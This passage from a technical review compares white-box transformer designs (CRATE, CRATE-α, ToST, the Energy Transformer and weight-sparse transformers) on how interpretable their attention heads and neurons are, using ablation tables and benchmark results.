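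For each model, the researchers used the head that segmented best. CRATE-Small has 12 heads per layer, so if the ViT-Small had its usual six, they had twice as many heads per layer to choose from in CRATE.

They also looked for heads with a meaning. They ran one image through CRATE, such as a photograph of a horse, picked four heads by eye and viewed those heads' maps for other animals. The four heads seemed to follow legs, bodies, faces and ears, respectively. Analysts want descriptions like these, but the researchers didn't score them on a large set of new images, count the exceptions or remove the heads to see what failed.

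### Does any result isolate the tied attention?

CRATE changes both halves of a transformer layer, so a comparison with a ViT can't show which half matters. Yu and colleagues therefore swapped each half separately, which gives four designs, including CRATE and the ViT. The longer CRATE paper adds classification accuracy for all four.

| Attention | Other block | mIoU | Object detection (AP50) | ImageNet accuracy |
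|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | sparse coding | 23.9 | 2.1 | 74.2% |
| Tied | MLP | 22.0 | 0.2 | 79.2% |
| Ordinary | sparse coding | 18.4 | 0.1 | 77.8% |
| Ordinary | MLP | 14.1 | 0.1 | 80.9% |

The second and fourth rows come closest to isolating the effect of tying. With an ordinary MLP in both models, tying raised the segmentation score by 7.9 points and lowered accuracy by 1.7. Sparse coding alone raised segmentation by 4.3 points and lowered accuracy by 3.1. For segmentation from attention maps, tying therefore seems to matter more than sparse coding, and it reduced accuracy less.

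The results were different for object detection, which was tested by grouping patches with similar internal vectors. Neither change helped much on its own. Only the complete CRATE reached 2.1, which is still very low.

Better segmentation also doesn't necessarily mean that a head is easier to understand. In a tied head, the attention map shows how similar each patch is to the class token. Patches of one object tend to resemble each other, so the map will often outline the object. An ordinary head can attend for other reasons, so its map may look messier even if its vectors separate the object from the background equally well. One could check this by using the similarity between keys in the ordinary ViT as the mask. If that mask segments as well as CRATE's, the tie has only made existing information visible in the attention pattern, which would be convenient for an analyst but wouldn't make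 the computation simpler.

The swap also doesn't show which tie is responsible. The tied model uses one matrix for queries, keys and values, but a model with only Q=K might produce the same maps, because the values don't affect where a head attends.

### CRATE-α gets its accuracy from the other block

In *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) aimed to fix CRATE's poor scaling. Their version, CRATE-α, keeps the tied attention and changes only the sparse-coding block. The gains below are for a Base model with large patches, whose accuracy on ImageNet started at 68.5%.

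| Change | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Four times as many patterns in the dictionary, and two correction steps | 5.3 points |
| A separate dictionary for writing the result back | 2.0 points |
| A skip connection around the block | 0.7 points |

With smaller patches, CRATE-α reached 83.2% at Base size and 85.1% at Large size.

The second change unties weights that the derivation had tied. After all three changes, the block uses one matrix to compute a sparse code $a$ from the stream and a second matrix, $\hat D$, to add $\hat D a$ back to the stream. If the block made one correction step instead of two, it would be an ordinary two-layer MLP with ReLU and a fixed threshold. The stream's coordinates are also no longer directly linked to the patterns, because the sparse code is now in a hidden layer.

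So a model with tied attention can classify images well, but CRATE approached the performance of ordinary transformers by becoming more like them outside the attention layers. Its attention matrices are simpler to analyze, but they sit next to a much larger block. Yang and colleagues report that the model remained interpretable. They measured this by unsupervised object detection, which improved slightly over the original CRATE but does not cover what the larger block computes.

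On text, the gap is wider. The validation losses of Yang and colleagues allow a rough comparison with GPT-2:

| Model | Weights | Validation loss | Perplexity relative to GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 2.85 | |
| CRATE | 60M | 3.37 | +68% |
| CRATE-α | 57M | 3.28 | +54% |
| CRATE-α | 120M | 3.14 | +34% |

The larger CRATE-α had completed only 55% of the planned training and would have improved further. Even so, its deficit is close to the 25% that Kayyam and colleagues found for Q=K=V in an otherwise ordinary text generator, so much of the deficit may come from the attention.

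### Neuron explanations in a language model

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, tested whether CRATE's parts are easier to describe. They trained CRATE and GPT-2 models with one to twelve layers on 100 to 160 billion tokens. For each neuron, a language model generated a short explanation from texts on which the neuron was active. A second model used only that explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on new text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity, apparently in percent.

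Bai and Ma used three versions of this test. The first mixes texts that strongly activate the neuron with random ones, the second uses only random texts, and the third uses short excerpts.

| Layers | Mixed texts: CRATE / GPT-2 | Random texts: CRATE / GPT-2 | Short excerpts: CRATE / GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
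| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

GPT-2 scores clearly higher than CRATE with one layer, but lower in every other comparison. The paper's headline improvement of up to 103% comes from random texts with six layers. With twelve layers, CRATE's advantage is 7% on mixed texts and 3% on short excerpts. All the scores are low, and a correlation of 0.07 means the explanation predicts almost nothing about the neuron.

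CRATE predicted the next token less well than GPT-2, so its neurons might be easier to explain only because the model does less. Bai and Ma checked this by scoring the twelve-layer CRATE halfway through training, when it predicted text worse, and found that its neurons were less interpretable than at the end. They also note that the twelve-layer CRATE has about as many weights as the six-layer GPT-2 but scores higher on interpretability. These controls are sensible, but neither compares CRATE with a GPT-2 that predicts equally well.

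The study provides very little evidence about tied attention, because all the neurons it scores come from the sparse-coding block or the MLP. Bai and Ma credit the built-in sparse coding. Testing whether the tie contributes would require repeating the earlier swap on text, by putting tied attention into GPT-2, leaving its MLPs unchanged and scoring the same neurons.

A different method, the sparse autoencoder, raised the short-excerpt scores far more. It is a separate network that rewrites a trained model's activations as a longer list of mostly inactive features. Adding one raised GPT-2's score by 38.1 points and CRATE's by 34.8. On mixed texts, it raised GPT-2's score by only 6.5 points and lowered CRATE's by 10.2, so the ranking depends heavily on the test. The autoencoder also reconstructs activations imperfectly, which introduces an error that CRATE's own sparse code doesn't have.

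### Separating two roles in CRATE's successor

The Token Statistics Transformer (ToST) builds on CRATE but never compares tokens in pairs. Each token instead gets a membership in every head's subspace, based on the length of its projection there:

$$\pi_{ih} = \operatorname{softmax}_h\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{2\eta}\lVert U_h^\top x_i\rVert^2\Big).$$

The head then rescales each coordinate of the projection according to that coordinate's mean squared value across the head's members. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of tokens, whereas in ordinary attention it grows quadratically.

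Here $U_h$ determines which tokens belong to a head and also supplies the axes along which the head changes them. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR2 Objective*, argue that this dual use forces tokens into subspaces that don't suit them. They compute membership from a separate learned vector for each head and use that membership to switch off heads that are unnecessary for a given image.

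| Model size | ToST | Roles separated | Extra weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 65.42% | 66.87% | 0.01M |
| Small | 77.90% | 78.98% | 0.05M |

The accuracies are for ImageNet. A gain of more than a point for so few extra weights suggests that the coupling had been lowering accuracy. But the new version also adds the switching and applies RoPE to the membership input, so separation may not account for the whole gain. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that their objective is always better, but the proof assumes that the new subspaces are selections from the old ones, which doesn't hold for two models trained separately.

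Even with the separation, each head still has one main projection rather than separate queries, keys and values. An analyst has one more vector per head to explain, but can read directly what makes a token a member. Liu and colleagues show membership maps in which the foreground of an image is concentrated in certain heads, though they don't measure how well the maps match real objects.

### The Energy Transformer

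In CRATE, the approximations break the link between a layer and the quantity it should lower. Each layer also has its own subspaces, so the quantity changes from one layer to the next. The Energy Transformer, which Hoover and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids both problems. It applies one block repeatedly, and the block's update is the exact downhill direction of a single function, the energy. For one head, leaving out normalisation and constants, the attention part of the energy is

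$$E = -\sum_i \log\sum_{j\neq i} e^{s_{ij}}, \qquad s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j .$$

It is low when every token has at least one other token that it matches well. Differentiating gives the update:

$$-\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\,W_{QK}\,x_j \;+\; \sum_{k} A_{ki}\,W_{QK}^\top x_k .$$

The first term is ordinary attention with $W_V = W_K$ and $W_O = W_Q^\top$, so the OV circuit equals the QK circuit, as in CRATE's theory. But queries and keys have separate weights, so token $i$'s score for token $j$ can differ from $j$'s score for $i$. The sum omits $j=i$, which prevents a token from attending to itself.

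The second term, which has no counterpart in a normal transformer, changes token $i$ whenever another token attends to it. Another term replaces the MLP and uses one matrix for both reading and writing.

If the steps are small enough, the energy falls at every step until the vectors settle, so an analyst knows in advance that the computation won't cycle. The analyst can also split the attention energy by head and by token to see which parts fall, and few other architectures allow both.

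But the guarantee holds for any weights, including random ones, so it can't explain what a particular trained model has learned. Training shapes the energy function, which is as complicated as the matrices inside it, and the guarantee doesn't show where the function's minima are or why they are there. If the model fills in a missing part of an image wrongly, the wrong answer can also be at a minimum.

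The guarantee is also hard to keep in text generation. With a causal mask, the tokens that attend to token $i$ come after it, so the second term would pass information about later text back to earlier positions. A text generator would have to drop this term, and its update would then no longer follow the gradient. Hoover and colleagues tested the design on image completion and on graphs.

### Weight sparsity as a different constraint

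In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried instead to make transformers readable by forcing most of their weights to be zero during training. They left the roles of the matrices separate. For a set of simple tasks in Python code, they then removed as much of each model as they could while it still did the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary models with a similar training loss. Studies of shared weights mostly lack this kind of comparison at equal performance. However, sparse models need much more compute to train to the same ability.

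One of the circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. One early neuron responds to quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes the two. A later head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit is easy to read because separate weights determine where the head looks and what it copies. A head with K=V would have to carry both signals in one vector.

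Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights. They set each weight to zero, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and asked a language model for up to 100 short rules describing those places. A rule might be that the current token is "import" or "from". For a rule to count as good, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else could recover no more than 25%. Rules that applied to over half of all positions didn't count.

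They repeated the test on text the language model had not seen. "Robust" means that a rule held reliably across ten such samples.

| Model | Weights with a valid rule, one new sample | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python code) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary story model, same architecture | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (ordinary) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

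The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which differs from both columns. The choice of language model also changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, so the ranking is more reliable than any single figure. Sparse models ranked first in every version. The two story models are the fairest comparison, but the test doesn't control for how well each predicts text.

These rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, and the sampled weights come from MLPs rather than attention. Drori, who trained the story models, warns in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) that circuits in such models may be unfaithful, meaning that they do the task in a different way from the full model.

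The same test would make little sense for the individual weights of a CRATE head, because the head's internal coordinates can still be rotated without changing what it computes. In the ideal version of CRATE, the eigenvectors of $U_hU_h^\top$ don't help either, because all 64 nonzero eigenvalues equal 1 and no direction within the subspace stands out. Sparsity removes most of this freedom to rotate, since a rotation would make zero weights nonzero.

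A version for whole heads is possible, though. A good starting point would be the two models from the component swap that have ordinary MLPs, because their accuracies are already close (79.2% and 80.9%). Researchers could train them until they perform equally well and compare the smallest circuits that still do a given task. They could also write a rule for when each head matters, restore the head's output only on the images where the rule applies, and count how many rules still work on new images. None of the CRATE studies above ran such a test on its attention heads.
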